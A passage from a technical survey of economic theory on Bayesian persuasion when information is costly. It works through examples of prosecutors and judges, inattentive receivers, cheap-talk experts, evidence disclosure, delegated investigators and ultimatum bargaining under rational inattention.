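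The sender's best signal leaves the receiver with a belief of 0 or 0.75. At 0.75, her price for information is 2.08, and she buys a signal that moves her belief to 0.81 or 0.19. She then takes his preferred action 91% of the time. If he supplied that evidence himself, her price at 0.81 would be 1.83, so she would buy more information and sometimes choose the action he likes least. His expected payoff is 1.21 when he lets her learn, compared with 1.14 from the best signal that gives her no reason to buy information.

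When the sender informs several players who can each learn more, he may have no best signal, even if the cost of learning is uniformly posterior separable. *Existence of equilibria in persuasion games with costly information acquisition* (Montes, 2025) shows that a best signal always exists if the cost satisfies a stronger version of this condition and the players settle on the equilibrium the sender prefers. It also gives an example with no best signal, in which the cost satisfies only the ordinary version.

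The proof also assumes that the receiver's signals are as flexible as the sender's. Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger (2020), in *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, study a certifier who combines what applicants disclose with tests of her own. In this model, as Matysková and Montes describe it, the receiver pays a fixed fee for a test of fixed accuracy. Giving the judge such a test changes the prosecutor's best strategy.

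Suppose the receiver can pay a fee of c to run a single test that is right 80% of the time. If she follows its result, her payoff is 0.8 − c. This beats an immediate verdict when her belief is between 0.2 + c and 0.8 − c.

When the fee is almost zero, the prosecutor leaves the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty at 0.2 in five cases out of six and at 0.8 in the sixth. At 0.8 she convicts without running the test. At 0.2 she is almost indifferent about running the test but does so, and 32% of the time it points to guilt and raises her belief to 0.5, just enough for her to convict. In total she convicts 43% of defendants, compared with 37.5% if the prosecutor had left her no reason to run the test.

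The prosecutor can't supply the test result himself, because the judge would then reach a belief of 0.5 with her own test still unused, and she would run it. He benefits because she can run it only once. A judge who could buy any signal at an entropy cost would buy stronger evidence before convicting.

Once the fee exceeds about 0.064, he does better by giving her enough evidence to make the test unnecessary. At a fee of 0.07, he leaves her with a belief of 0 or 0.73. She pays nothing, and her verdicts are correct 89% of the time, compared with 80% when the test is almost free. She therefore prefers the more expensive test, even with only two states and two verdicts. Bizzotto and colleagues similarly find that a certifier may want to commit to a test that costs more or is less accurate, because applicants then disclose more.

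## What happens when the receiver must pay to take in what the sender says?

The judge in the last section read the prosecutor's report for free and paid only for her own investigations. But reading is often the part that takes the most effort. Jain and Whitmeyer (2019), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, cite an estimate that a doctor would need six hundred hours just to skim one month's research relevant to general practice.

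Two easily confused models of this cost differ in what the receiver pays for. In both, she knows which signal the sender has committed to, decides before its realization arrives how closely to attend to it, and can't learn more than it contains.

### Paying for the message or for the state

In Bloedel and Segal's model, she pays to make out the message. If s is the realization and m is what she perceives, then

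cost = λ I(s; m) = λ [I(ω; m) + I(s; m | ω)]

where I stands for mutual information. The term I(ω; m) is the amount she learns about the state. The term I(s; m | ω) is the amount she learns about the message beyond that, which is just the noise the sender mixed in.

In *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), the receiver's cost depends only on what she learns about the state. If entropy measures her uncertainty, the cost is λ I(ω; m), with no noise term.

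If information were free, the prosecutor would choose an investigation that returns g for all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. Reading the result without error removes 0.195 nats of uncertainty about guilt, so it costs the judge 0.195λ if she pays for the state. If she pays for the message, she pays for the entropy of a result that is g 60% of the time, which is 0.673λ. The extra 0.478λ comes from the innocent defendants, whose results are partly random. A report that stated the truth would cost 0.611λ in either model, so a judge who pays for the message pays more to read the vague report than the complete one.

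Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei suggest in *Optimal Attention Management* (2022) that an attention cost defined on the message suits the effort of deciphering what someone says, while one defined on the state suits the processing of available data. In Bloedel and Segal's main model, the choice of words makes no difference because the receiver can costlessly ignore any difference between messages that support the same belief. This may not hold with other attention costs, and Bloedel notes in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that a retailer might then care about the colour or font of a product description.

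### Why a well-meaning sender may hold something back

Suppose the sender wants the receiver to decide well but ignores the effort it takes her, like a teacher who cares about exam results but not hours of study. With two states, he should disclose everything in both models. Consider a judge who starts at 50:50 and whose information cost is λ = 1 per nat. If all the evidence is available, she learns until her belief in guilt is 0.27 or 0.73. If the sender withheld exonerating evidence so that her belief could not fall below 0.4, she would also stop sooner on the other side, at 0.71. Less reliable acquittals would make learning worth less to her, and there is nothing else about the case for her to study instead.

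Lipnowski and colleagues prove that full disclosure is best in every decision problem if and only if there are only two states. With three or more states, the sender can sometimes improve the receiver's decisions by removing some details, because the receiver then attends to others that matter more.

Their 2022 paper fully solves an example in which a student faces exam questions whose correct answers are true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). He can answer with any number between −1 and 1, and he loses the square of its distance from the correct answer. His attention cost is κ times the expected squared distance between his prior and posterior beliefs, or equivalently κ times the expected fall in residual variance. The teacher chooses how to label the questions in her lesson, and wants only to reduce his losses on the exam.

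The student will pay attention to every label if, for each pair of neighbouring labels,

|a′ − a| ≥ √κ ‖μ′ − μ‖

where a and a′ are his answers after the two labels, and ‖μ′ − μ‖ is the straight-line distance between the beliefs they lead to. A distinction has to change his answer by enough to justify the change in his beliefs. Under accurate labels, "uncertain" and "true" lead to answers 1 apart and beliefs √2 apart, so he attends to the difference only if κ is at most 1/2. "False" and "true" lead to answers 2 apart, with beliefs again √2 apart, so he'll still attend to that difference at any κ up to 2.

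Suppose all three answers are equally likely and κ = 0.8. If the labels are accurate, the student takes a shortcut. He learns only which way a question leans, treating each uncertain one as true or false at random, and answers 2/3 or −2/3. His expected loss is 0.222. The teacher does better by labelling 21% of the true and false questions "uncertain". The shortcut would then support answers of only ±0.53, which makes it less useful, so the student becomes just willing to read every label. He answers 1, −1 or 0 and is wrong only on the mislabelled questions, which reduces his expected loss to 0.138.

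The best labels change as attention becomes more expensive:

| κ | Best labels | Loss with accurate labels | Loss with best labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Accurate | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 21% of true and false questions labelled uncertain | 0.222 | 0.138 |
| 1 | All uncertain questions labelled false | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| 1.8 | 79% of uncertain questions labelled false, the rest true | 0.222 | 0.205 |
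| Above 2 | Any | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Lipnowski and colleagues call the labelling at κ = 0.8 downplaying, because the teacher sometimes reports an extreme state as the middle one. At 1 and 1.8 she exaggerates, reporting the middle state as an extreme one. Exaggeration causes more mistakes, but smaller ones. With this prior, she switches from downplaying to exaggerating at κ = 6/7. She can label all the uncertain questions false up to κ = 1.5, but beyond that she has to divide them between the two extremes to keep his attention. The cutoffs at 6/7 and 1.5 depend on the prior, while those at 1/2 and 2 don't.

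The student doesn't gain from this if we count his effort. At κ = 0.8, his exam losses and attention costs total 0.40 with accurate labels and 0.50 with the teacher's. He would always prefer accurate labels, since he could ignore as much of them as he liked.

Entropy costs give a similar reason to withhold. Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, study a receiver with two actions and a sender who agrees with her about which is better. He does best to reveal the low-stakes states exactly and to pool the others. For example, suppose a manager has to approve or reject projects whose net values are ±0.2, ±2 and ±6, all equally likely, and λ = 1. By the logit solution from the last section, she misjudges a project described as worth x with probability 1/(1 + e^|x|), and the mistake costs her |x|. An assistant could write three kinds of report:

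- Exact values: she misjudges 12% of the medium projects and 0.2% of the large ones. Her average loss from mistakes is 0.114.
- A bare recommendation to approve or reject: her average loss is 0.167.
- Exact values for the small projects and a recommendation for the rest: her average loss is 0.078.

In the last of these, each recommendation covers projects worth 2 and 6, or 4 on average, so she reads it carefully and gets it wrong only 1.8% of the time. She makes a few more mistakes on large projects and far fewer on medium ones. Recommendations that also covered the small projects would be less worth reading, so a bare recommendation does worse here than a full set of figures, although it would be ideal for a manager who read everything. The grouping adds no random noise, so the costs and losses are the same whether she pays for the message or for the state.

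These results hold only if the receiver can vary her total attention. Bloedel and Segal show that if she had a fixed capacity and using it had no further cost, a sender who shared her aims should always disclose everything, because the receiver would put that capacity to its best use herself.

### When the sender always wants the same decision

The prosecutor withholds evidence for a different reason, but an inattentive judge limits how much he can withhold. With any reading cost, the judge would ignore the report from his original investigation, so he has to produce one worth reading.

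Start with a judge who pays for information about the state. Let p be her belief when she acquits and q her belief when she convicts. At q, convicting instead of acquitting raises her chance of being right by 2q − 1. She reads carefully enough to reach q only if

2q − 1 ≥ λ D(q‖p)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The prosecutor chooses p and q to convict as often as possible, so he makes this hold with equality. The judge's payoff after paying for her attention is then 0.7 + λ D(0.3‖p), where 0.7 is what she would get by acquitting everyone unread.

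If the judge's information cost is for reading the message instead, the prosecutor always uses one message to prove innocence. If the judge read the other message, g, without error, her belief would be q, but she sometimes misreads it. The table compares the two models at a prior of 0.3.

| λ | State: p and q | State: convictions | State: judge's payoff | Message: q after g | Message: convictions | Message: judge's payoff |
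|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 and 0.56 | 50% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 43% | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 and 0.61 | 41% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 32% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 and 0.67 | 28% | 0.73 | 1 | 24% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.27 and 0.70 | 7% | 0.70 | 1 | 7% | 0.70 |

Beyond λ ≈ 1.18 she reads nothing in either model and acquits everyone.

*Persuasion under costly learning* (Wei, 2021) analyses the case where the receiver bears a cost for learning about the state, and her payoff is not monotone in that cost. When attention costs nothing, the prosecutor leaves the judge indifferent and she gains nothing. When attention is too costly, she doesn't read. At intermediate costs, he must offer her a surplus to keep her reading, so a judge with a small attention cost does better than one with none. Jain and Whitmeyer report that Wei also shows the sender always leaves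 the receiver with strictly less information than she would choose to absorb from full disclosure. At λ = 0.5, full disclosure would give her a payoff of 0.76 instead of 0.73.

When reading the message is costly, the prosecutor reveals everything at λ = 0.5. Noise would help him get innocent people convicted, but the judge would incur a cost to read through it, so he does better without it. This model's higher reading costs therefore benefit the judge on balance. Bloedel and Segal likewise find that higher attention costs tend to lead to more informative disclosure.

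With more than two states, a self-interested sender may also supply detail to distract the receiver. Suppose a shop wants to sell as much as possible. Half its products are worth 3 more to the customer than they cost, a quarter are worth 1 less, and a quarter are worth 5 less. The customer pays λ = 1 per nat to take in the shop's message. If the shop labels its products only "good" or "bad", she buys 50% of them and misjudges about 5%. If it uses the labels "good", "slightly bad" and "terrible", she buys 56% and misjudges 10%. She still rarely buys the terrible products, but it isn't worth it to her to separate the slightly bad from the good as carefully, so she buys 32% of the slightly bad ones.

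The customer is better off with the detailed labels, so "distract" is a slightly misleading word. Extra detail can't hurt a customer who can ignore it without effort. Her choices are marginally worse, but the attention she saves more than makes up for that, and her payoff after attention costs rises from 0.86 to 0.92.

### Competing senders

Jain and Whitmeyer ask whether competition makes senders reveal more. Two firms each have a product that is good (worth 1 to the buyer) with probability μ and bad (worth 0) otherwise, independently of each other. Each firm wants to be chosen and commits to a signal about its own product. The buyer visits one firm, sees what signal it offers and decides how much of it to take in, at a cost of κ(x − μ)² for reaching belief x that the product is good. She may then visit the other firm on the same terms, or buy from it without inspecting its signal.

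An equilibrium with no disclosure always exists, because a buyer who expects to learn nothing visits nobody, so she would never notice a firm that had started to disclose. But both firms disclosing everything is also an equilibrium if

κ > max{1/(4μ), 1/(4(1 − μ))}

Above this threshold, the buyer wants to study only one firm. At μ = 0.5 and κ = 1, she studies the first firm until her belief that its product is good reaches 0.25 or 0.75. At 0.75 she buys from it, and at 0.25 she buys from the rival without further study. If the first firm withheld its information, she would study the rival in the same way and each firm would still make the sale half the time, so withholding gains a firm nothing. This argument fails below the threshold, because the buyer wants to study both firms and can't fully replace what one of them withholds.

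In a later version, *Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer* (2021), Jain and Whitmeyer point out that the buyer may get a better product than if attention were free. With free attention and μ = 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which her belief about each firm's product is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and she gets a good product two thirds of the time. With κ just above 0.5, full disclosure becomes an equilibrium, and she gets a good product about three quarters of the time. Her payoff still falls from 0.67 to about 0.62 because her attention costs outweigh the improvement.

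This seems a rather weak reason to expect firms to disclose. A firm in the full-disclosure equilibrium loses nothing by withholding information, and no disclosure is also an equilibrium.

### Attention as a chance of seeing the report

With an entropy-based cost, the receiver can choose exactly which distinctions to notice. In Dall'Ara's (2025) *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver*, the receiver chooses only an effort level e, the probability that she sees the signal realization. If she doesn't see it, she keeps her prior. The cost of effort doesn't depend on what the signal contains, just as scrolling through a news feed takes time whether or not there is any news in it.

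In this model, too, a small attention cost makes a self-interested sender disclose more than he would without one. Suppose the judge must pay a flat fee F to see the prosecutor's result. If the result leaves her with a belief of 0 or q, it is worth 0.6 − 0.3/q to her, and the prosecutor chooses q so that this equals the fee. A fee of 0.1 raises q from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers convictions from 60% to 50%. A fee of 0.2 raises q to 0.75 and lowers convictions to 40%.

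The judge no longer benefits. Her payoff stays at 0.7 whatever the fee, because the prosecutor gives her just enough information to cover it. Under an entropy cost, she could save some attention by reading less carefully, so he had to leave her a surplus to prevent that. A flat fee removes that option because she sees either the whole result or none of it.

The receiver's gain isn't specific to entropy costs. She can also skim under the quadratic cost κ(x − μ)², and her payoff rises as 0.7 + 0.09κ until κ is about 0.8. Over that range, the prosecutor keeps proving innocence with certainty and only raises q, so his evidence becomes strictly more informative. With an entropy cost on the state, p rises above zero as soon as λ is positive, because certainty is so costly to absorb. Blackwell's ordering then doesn't rank the new evidence against the old.

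The sender can still do best by revealing bad news and pooling good news. Dall'Ara's sender doesn't know how good a product has to be before the receiver will buy it. If his uncertainty about her cutoff has a single peak, one of his best signals reveals every state below some threshold and pools all the states above it. According to Dall'Ara, Bloedel and Segal's self-interested sender does the same, but his uncertainty about what the receiver will do comes from the chance that she misreads him. Dall'Ara's sender also gains nothing by offering different signals to different types of receiver, since a single signal can produce the same effort and decisions.

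In this model, the well-meaning teacher no longer has a reason to withhold information. Dall'Ara shows that a more informative signal always makes the receiver at least as willing to exert effort, so full disclosure improves both what she sees and her chance of seeing it. Withholding helped the earlier student because he could choose which distinctions to ignore, and the teacher could make his preferred shortcut less attractive. Here the student has no such shortcut, because he either reads the whole lesson or skips it.

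## What changes when the sender cannot commit, is already informed, or hires an investigator?

So far, the prosecutor has had to report whatever his investigation found, has started out knowing no more than the judge, and has run the tests himself. If we relax any of these assumptions, the cost of information also affects what the sender is willing to reveal, what the receiver can infer from the choice of signal, or what the sender has to pay someone else to investigate.

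### An expert who tells all she knows

In Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, an expert who knows the exact state reveals only an interval that contains it. In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei 2015), the expert chooses what to learn, at a cost, before she speaks, and the receiver doesn't see her choice. In every equilibrium where she doesn't randomize over what to learn, she passes on everything she knows.

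To see why, suppose an adviser pays to find out whether demand for a product is low, medium or high, but gives her client the same advice when it is medium as when it is high. She could have paid less to learn only whether demand is low, without changing her advice at any level of demand. The client can't see what she studied, so he would respond to the advice as before. Her original plan therefore can't have been her best.

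Pei models information as a partition of the possible states into groups, where the expert learns which group contains the true state. The argument requires that whenever a partition is available, every coarser partition made by merging some of its groups is also available and costs strictly less. Entropy-based costs satisfy this second requirement. If the three levels of demand are equally likely, learning the exact level removes 1.10 nats of entropy, while learning only whether demand is low removes 0.64. A flat fee for any study, however detailed, would violate the requirement. The result holds for almost any preferences the players have, but only if the expert starts with no private information and has no other use for what she learns.

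An expert who discloses everything he learns may still convey little. Under cheap talk the prosecutor can't influence the judge, so he pays for no tests and has nothing to communicate. The conflict of interest still reduces the information available to the judge, but it does so by discouraging the expert from gathering it.

Costs can also reverse which advice is more precise. Pei takes a state spread evenly between 0 and 1, a client who wants his action to equal the state, and an adviser who wants it to be higher by b. Learning which of several intervals contains the state costs c(1 − Σ pᵢ³), where pᵢ is the length of interval i. This is proportional to what the information is worth to a decision maker. In equilibrium, each interval is longer than the one below it by

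4b / (1 − 12c)

When c is zero, the difference is 4b, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, so the adviser is vaguer when she recommends a high action. When c is greater than 1/12, the difference is negative, so she is more precise when she recommends a high action.

Suppose b = 1/16 and there are two intervals. The boundary between them is at 0.375 if information is free, 0.19 if c = 0.05, and 0.66 if c = 0.15. The adviser is always tempted to move the boundary down in secret so that she can recommend the high action more often. Her information cost is highest when the intervals are equal in length, so if the boundary is above the middle, moving it down raises her cost. When c is large enough, this deters her, and the client can trust a high recommendation. For c between 0.0625 and 0.104, no informative equilibrium exists, because the cost is too high to support a boundary below the middle and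 too low to support one above it. When c is above 1/6, she learns nothing. Pei extends the reversal to a class of costs that includes Shannon entropy.

### When the client sees what she studied

Pei's proof fails if the client can observe the adviser's choice of study. He would notice if she studied demand in less detail and might respond differently to her advice, so she may learn things she can't fully pass on.

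Kreutzkamp (2022) studies this case with posterior-separable costs and finds that in efficient equilibria the expert still generally reveals everything she has acquired. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, give the logic for free experiments. An expert who blurs her reports in equilibrium could instead run a blurrier experiment and report its result truthfully, with the same outcome. When information is costly, the blurrier experiment also lowers the information cost. Unlike Pei's result, Kreutzkamp's doesn't cover every equilibrium, because the client might respond badly to a less detailed study.

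Knowing less can make an adviser more credible. With b = 1/16 again, an adviser who knew the state exactly could convey at most three intervals, with lengths of 0.08, 0.33 and 0.58. Suppose instead that the adviser has learned only which of eight equal intervals contains the state, and the client knows this. The actions the adviser can induce are then 1/8 apart, and her ideal action is 1/16 above the one that honest advice would produce. Exaggerating by one interval would leave her just as far from her ideal, so she has no reason to lie. The client's average squared error is 0.0013, compared with 0.020 when the adviser knows the state exactly.

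If the client couldn't see what she had studied, she would secretly shift the boundaries, so the eight equal intervals would not be an equilibrium. A small shift in a boundary between equal intervals barely changes the entropy cost, so the cost wouldn't deter her. Kreutzkamp and Lou (2025) analyse the same trade-off in *Persuasion without ex-post commitment*, for a sender who commits to a signal but not to reporting it truthfully. Better information allows more precise messages but makes them less credible, and they find the exact conditions under which an imperfect signal is strictly better for the sender.

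Kreutzkamp also shows that the best information may not divide the states into intervals. If the players care only about the expected state, the solution mixes at most two "bi-pooling" policies. Such a policy pools states within certain intervals, with at most two posterior expectations in each, and reveals all other states. The states that lead to one expectation can lie on both sides of those that lead to the other. An adviser might use one message for moderate demand and another for demand that is either fairly low or fairly high, which never happens in Crawford and Sobel's model.

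### Evidence that the sender can withhold

If the sender has verifiable evidence, she can stay silent but can't lie. *Disclosure of endogenous information* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that when experts publicly choose what to investigate but see the results privately, requiring them to disclose those results doesn't change the set of equilibrium outcomes.

For example, with a uniform reference prior and k = 2, the prosecutor's best public investigation produces convictions in 46% of cases. Now suppose he can hide the results, but the judge knows which tests he ordered. If he says nothing, she assumes the result was exonerating and acquits. He therefore reports every incriminating result and gains nothing by hiding an exonerating one, so the conviction rate stays at 46%.

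He can't do better by planning to hide results, either. If he hides two results, the judge can't tell which of them occurred. A public investigation that never distinguished them would have led her to the same beliefs and cost no more.

Both steps rely on the judge knowing what the sender investigated. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the receiver sees neither the number of experiments nor their design, so when the sender reports nothing, she can't tell what he might be hiding.

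*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) compares public and secret investigation when the sender must also pay a fee to certify her findings. Consider, for example, a seller whose price equals the buyer's estimate of the product's value. If the buyer can see what she investigates, she investigates nothing, because information costs her money and can't raise her average price. Whatever she learns, the buyer's estimates average to his prior estimate.

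When the buyer can't see the seller's investigation, the seller can't commit to staying uninformed. She is tempted to run a test in secret, certify good news and keep quiet about bad news. The buyer expects this and pays less when she is silent. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that the buyer is never worse off when investigation is secret, and is strictly better off whenever the seller learns something.

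Their cost depends on the expected value of the product after the test, but an entropy cost creates the same temptation. Suppose the product is worth 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Information costs 0.5 per nat, measured from that prior, and certification costs 0.2. In equilibrium, the seller runs a test that moves her belief that the product is worth 1 to either 0.61 or 0.17. She certifies the first result, which occurs 29% of the time, and says nothing after the second. She gets 0.20 on average after both costs, but would get 0.30 if she could prove that she hadn't run a test. The buyer's average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

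The buyer wouldn't want certification to be free. Suppose it were, and suppose he took silence to mean that the product was worth α. The seller would certify any finding above α and hide any finding below it. She would never choose a test that left her estimate at exactly α, because a little more information in either direction would be worth more than it cost. Everything she hid would therefore be worse than α, so the buyer's assumption would be wrong. In the only equilibrium, she learns nothing and certifies that she learned nothing. A fee solves this problem because she also hides findings slightly above α, so the finding she hides can equal α, as the buyer assumes. But if the fee is too high (above about 0.235 in this example), she stops investigating.

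Information that costs little also has different effects from free information. Suppose the product's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and certification costs 0.2. If information is free, the seller certifies values above 0.4. Her average price is the same whether she learns the exact value or only that it exceeds 0.4, so both are equilibria. The buyer's average squared error is 0.005 if she learns the exact value and 0.023 if she learns only that it exceeds 0.4. If information has any cost, she no longer pays to learn the exact value. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that as the cost of information vanishes, every equilibrium approaches the worst of the equilibria with free information. Assuming that evidence is free may therefore be a poor approximation even when evidence costs very little.

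### A sender who already knows something

A drug company usually has laboratory results before it starts a clinical trial. Jiang models a company that privately holds such evidence and then publicly chooses a trial. The regulator learns from the trial's result and may also learn from the company's choice of trial.

The trial's cost depends on the company's own belief. In Jiang's main model, the company tests patients one at a time, which produces a cost based on log-likelihood ratios, and good and bad news can cost different amounts. A confident company expects more good news, so if good news costs more, the same trial can cost it more than it would cost a doubtful company.

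A confident company can prove its confidence by running a more informative trial if more informative trials are always relatively more attractive to confident companies. Economists call this the single-crossing property because the indifference curves of any two types of company, drawn over the possible trials, then cross at most once. Trials that cost nothing have this property, since an accurate trial is less likely to hurt a confident company.

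When trials are costly, companies that know different things still choose different trials, apart from any that find every trial too expensive, as long as good news isn't too much more expensive than bad news. If approval is worth 1 to the company, for example, and the cost parameter for bad news is 0.1, the parameter for good news can be up to 5.9 times as large. If the parameter for bad news is 1, the limit is 2.2 times. Within these limits, each company that runs a trial, except the least confident type, runs a more informative one than it would if the regulator already had the company's information, because otherwise a less confident company would copy it.

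This prediction relies on the D1 criterion, a rule for interpreting unexpected choices. If one type of company would gain from an unexpected trial under a wider range of regulator beliefs than another type would, the regulator doesn't attribute the trial to the second type. Under this rule, the confident type runs the more expensive trial to distinguish itself even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the company is the doubtful type.

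Above the limit, single crossing fails. The extra accuracy that would prove a company's confidence can be especially expensive for a confident company. Several or all types may then choose the same trial, which economists call pooling. If all types do, the regulator learns nothing from the choice. In some of these equilibria, the trial is also less informative than the one the company would have chosen without advance knowledge.

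A more informative trial doesn't by itself benefit the regulator. Companies, like the prosecutor, stop at the belief that just secures approval, so she gains nothing in either case. Jiang notes that she would gain if she could commit to a stricter standard. Companies' private information would then make her better off if bad news costs more to produce than good news, and could make her worse off if good news costs more.

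Jiang also solves the model with Shannon entropy measured from the company's own belief. Let p be the probability that a good drug passes the trial and q the probability that a bad one does. A company that believes its drug is good with probability μ passes with probability m = μp + (1 − μ)q. Its payoff is m minus k times the mutual information. After a small rise in p, the change in q that would leave its payoff the same, per unit of p, is

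[μ / (1 − μ)] × [k(ℓ(p) − ℓ(m)) − 1] / [1 + k(ℓ(m) − ℓ(q))]

where ℓ(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]. Single crossing requires this number to fall as μ rises.

Suppose k = 0.5 and a trial passes 60% of good drugs and 30% of bad ones. To pass one more percentage point of good drugs, a company with a belief of 0.2 that its drug is good would accept a fall of 0.11 points in q, the pass rate for bad drugs. A more confident company, with a belief of 0.4, would accept a fall of 0.34 points. If the trial instead passes 99% of good drugs, further accuracy is so expensive that both companies would need q to rise to compensate them, by 0.27 points for the doubtful company and 0.48 for the confident one. The confident company is now less willing to make the trade than the doubtful one because it expects to incur the cost of identifying good drugs more often.

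Single crossing therefore always fails under entropy for sufficiently informative trials, whereas under Jiang's main cost it fails only if good news is costly enough. But the failure is milder under entropy, because the indifference curves of two types can cross only twice, compared with up to three times under the main cost, so an equilibrium can have up to two types choosing each trial.

Measuring entropy from a fixed reference prior would make each trial cost the same for all companies, but it wouldn't fully restore single crossing. In the example, the ranking of the two companies reverses when the trial passes about 93% of good drugs. With a uniform reference prior and the same k, it reverses at about 99.8%, so most of the problem in this example comes from measuring entropy from the company's own belief. The rest remains because a higher q is worth less to the confident company, which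 doubts that its drug is bad. Even if more accuracy costs both companies the same, the confident one needs a larger rise in q to compensate it.

### Paying someone else to investigate

Prosecutors, investors and regulators often hire others to do their research. Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu study this in *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, with rating agencies, consultants and AI auditors as examples. A client hires an investigator, who privately chooses any signal and bears its cost. The receiver sees the result, which the investigator can't alter or hide, and then acts. The client can't observe the investigator's choice, so what the client pays the investigator can depend only on the receiver's action.

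The minimum payment follows from the investigator's decision to accept the job. Let Ū be what he could get elsewhere, and let V_M be his own benefit from the receiver's decision, apart from money. With an entropy cost of k per nat, he accepts if

expected payment + E[V_M] − k I(ω; s) ≥ Ū

where I(ω; s) is the mutual information between the state and his signal. If this holds with room to spare, the client can lower the payment for every action by the same amount. That doesn't change which signal the investigator prefers, so the client keeps lowering it until the two sides are equal. The minimum expected payment is therefore

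T = Ū − E[V_M] + k I(ω; s)

The client's payment, T, covers the cost of the information and what the investigator gives up, minus whatever he gains from the decision itself. Subtracting T from the client's benefit, V_P, leaves E[V_P + V_M] − k I(ω; s) − Ū. The client therefore wants the signal that maximizes their joint benefit after the cost of information, among those that payments can induce.

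A partisan prosecutor loses nothing by delegating to an investigator who cares only about money. Suppose k = 2, entropy is measured from the actual prior of 0.3, and Ū is zero. If the prosecutor ran the tests himself, he would get convictions in 50% of cases and keep 0.297 after costs. He can get the same result by paying the investigator 0.703 for a conviction and charging him 0.297 for an acquittal. The investigator then gets 1 more for a conviction than for an acquittal, which is what a conviction is worth to the prosecutor, so he chooses the same tests. His expected payment is 0.20, which just covers the cost of the tests.

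Under this contract, the investigator loses money whenever the judge acquits. If the prosecutor can't charge the investigator, the best contract for the prosecutor pays a bonus of about 0.45 per conviction and nothing otherwise. The conviction rate then falls to 33%, and the prosecutor keeps only 0.18. The formula for T doesn't apply here because it assumes payments can be negative.

The problem is more serious for a prosecutor who wants just verdicts, because no payment based on the verdict alone can get him the investigation he wants. When k = 1, he wants the investigation to leave the judge with a belief in guilt of either 0.27 or 0.73. An investigator who cares only about money and gets a bonus for convictions stops at 0.5, where the judge first becomes willing to convict. If the bonus is for acquittals, he runs no tests, because the judge already acquits at the prior.

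It helps if the investigator has his own stake in the outcome. The odds-ratio condition for the prosecutor who wanted just verdicts then carries over, with the joint benefit V_P + V_M in place of his payoff. Suppose the joint benefit is a straight line with slope m₋ where the judge acquits and another with slope m₊ where she convicts. The string touches the cost-adjusted graph smoothly at the lower and upper posteriors, μL and μH, so

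m₋ + kH′(μL) = m₊ + kH′(μH)

The slope of Shannon entropy is H′(μ) = ln[(1 − μ)/μ], so the odds of guilt at μH are e^((m₊ − m₋)/k) times the odds at μL. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues say this describes the best delegated investigation only if payments can induce it.

With two verdicts, this requirement is hard to meet. A bonus for a conviction adds the same amount at every belief where the judge convicts, so it raises that part of the investigator's payoff graph without changing its slope. Repeating the calculation with the investigator's payoff shows that his odds ratio depends only on his own stakes, whatever the bonus. It matches the jointly best ratio only if the client's payoff has the same slope on both sides of the conviction threshold.

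A partisan prosecutor's payoff meets the slope condition, since it is flat on both sides of the belief at which the judge becomes willing to convict. Suppose he values a conviction at 0.2 and hires an investigator who values a correct verdict at 1 and has an information cost of k = 1. Their joint benefit jumps at that threshold, but the slope condition still holds because both of the judge's possible final beliefs are away from the jump. Without a bonus, the investigator leaves the judge with a 0.27 or 0.73 belief in guilt, and she convicts 7% of defendants. With a bonus of 0.2 per conviction, her belief ends at 0.19 or 0.64, and she convicts 24%. The bonus makes incriminating results more common but weaker, and exonerating results rarer but stronger. The odds ratio between the two beliefs is 7.4 with or without the bonus.

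If this investigator would get 0.7 by turning down the job, the minimum payment is 0.7 − 0.767 + 0.082 = 0.015. The payment is small because the more accurate verdicts are worth 0.067 to him, which covers most of the 0.082 cost of the tests.

A fixed fee is enough if the investigator's stakes are the same as the client's. If his are half as large, he behaves as if information cost twice as much and investigates too little. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues cite earlier work by Whitmeyer and Zhang in which efficient contracts are possible because payments can also depend on the investigator's report and the true state. A prosecutor could use such a contract only if someone eventually found out whether the defendant was guilty.

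## What goes wrong when the prior is itself part of the equilibrium?

In all the games so far, the players took the prior probability of guilt, demand or quality as given. But when a borrower reads a mortgage contract, the lender has chosen the terms, so her prior belief about them is a conjecture about the lender's strategy. In equilibrium, that conjecture has to be correct. If entropy is measured from the prior she actually holds, the cost of reading the contract therefore depends on the lender's equilibrium strategy.

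### Free detection

In *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, Ravid (2020) studies a seller who makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The offer might be a long contract with many add-ons, and understanding it costs the buyer k per nat of information. She then accepts or refuses. In the simplest case, both know that the good is worth v to her. Let v = 90 and k = 18.

Suppose the buyer is certain that the price is 40. Her belief has zero entropy, which no signal can reduce, so every signal has zero information cost, including one that reveals only whether the price is 40. She uses that signal to monitor the seller perfectly, buying if the price is 40 and refusing otherwise. The seller can then do no better than ask for 40, so her belief is correct.

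Her refusal can be rational even though she would still gain at a price of 50. She learns from the signal only that the price isn't 40, and Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what she believes after an event she thought impossible, so she may conclude that the price is far above 90.

The same argument works for every price up to 90, so the model doesn't predict how the buyer and seller will divide the gains from trade. It also works for any value of k, so a buyer who finds contracts almost impossible to read can make the same threat as one who reads them easily.

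### Ravid's refinement

Ravid excludes these threats by requiring the buyer's strategy to make sense even if the seller occasionally makes mistakes. For each possible price, the buyer's strategy must be the limit of best responses to a sequence of conjectures that give that price a small positive probability and converge to the equilibrium conjecture. This requirement resembles Selten's trembling-hand perfection, an older test of whether a strategy survives small mistakes by other players.

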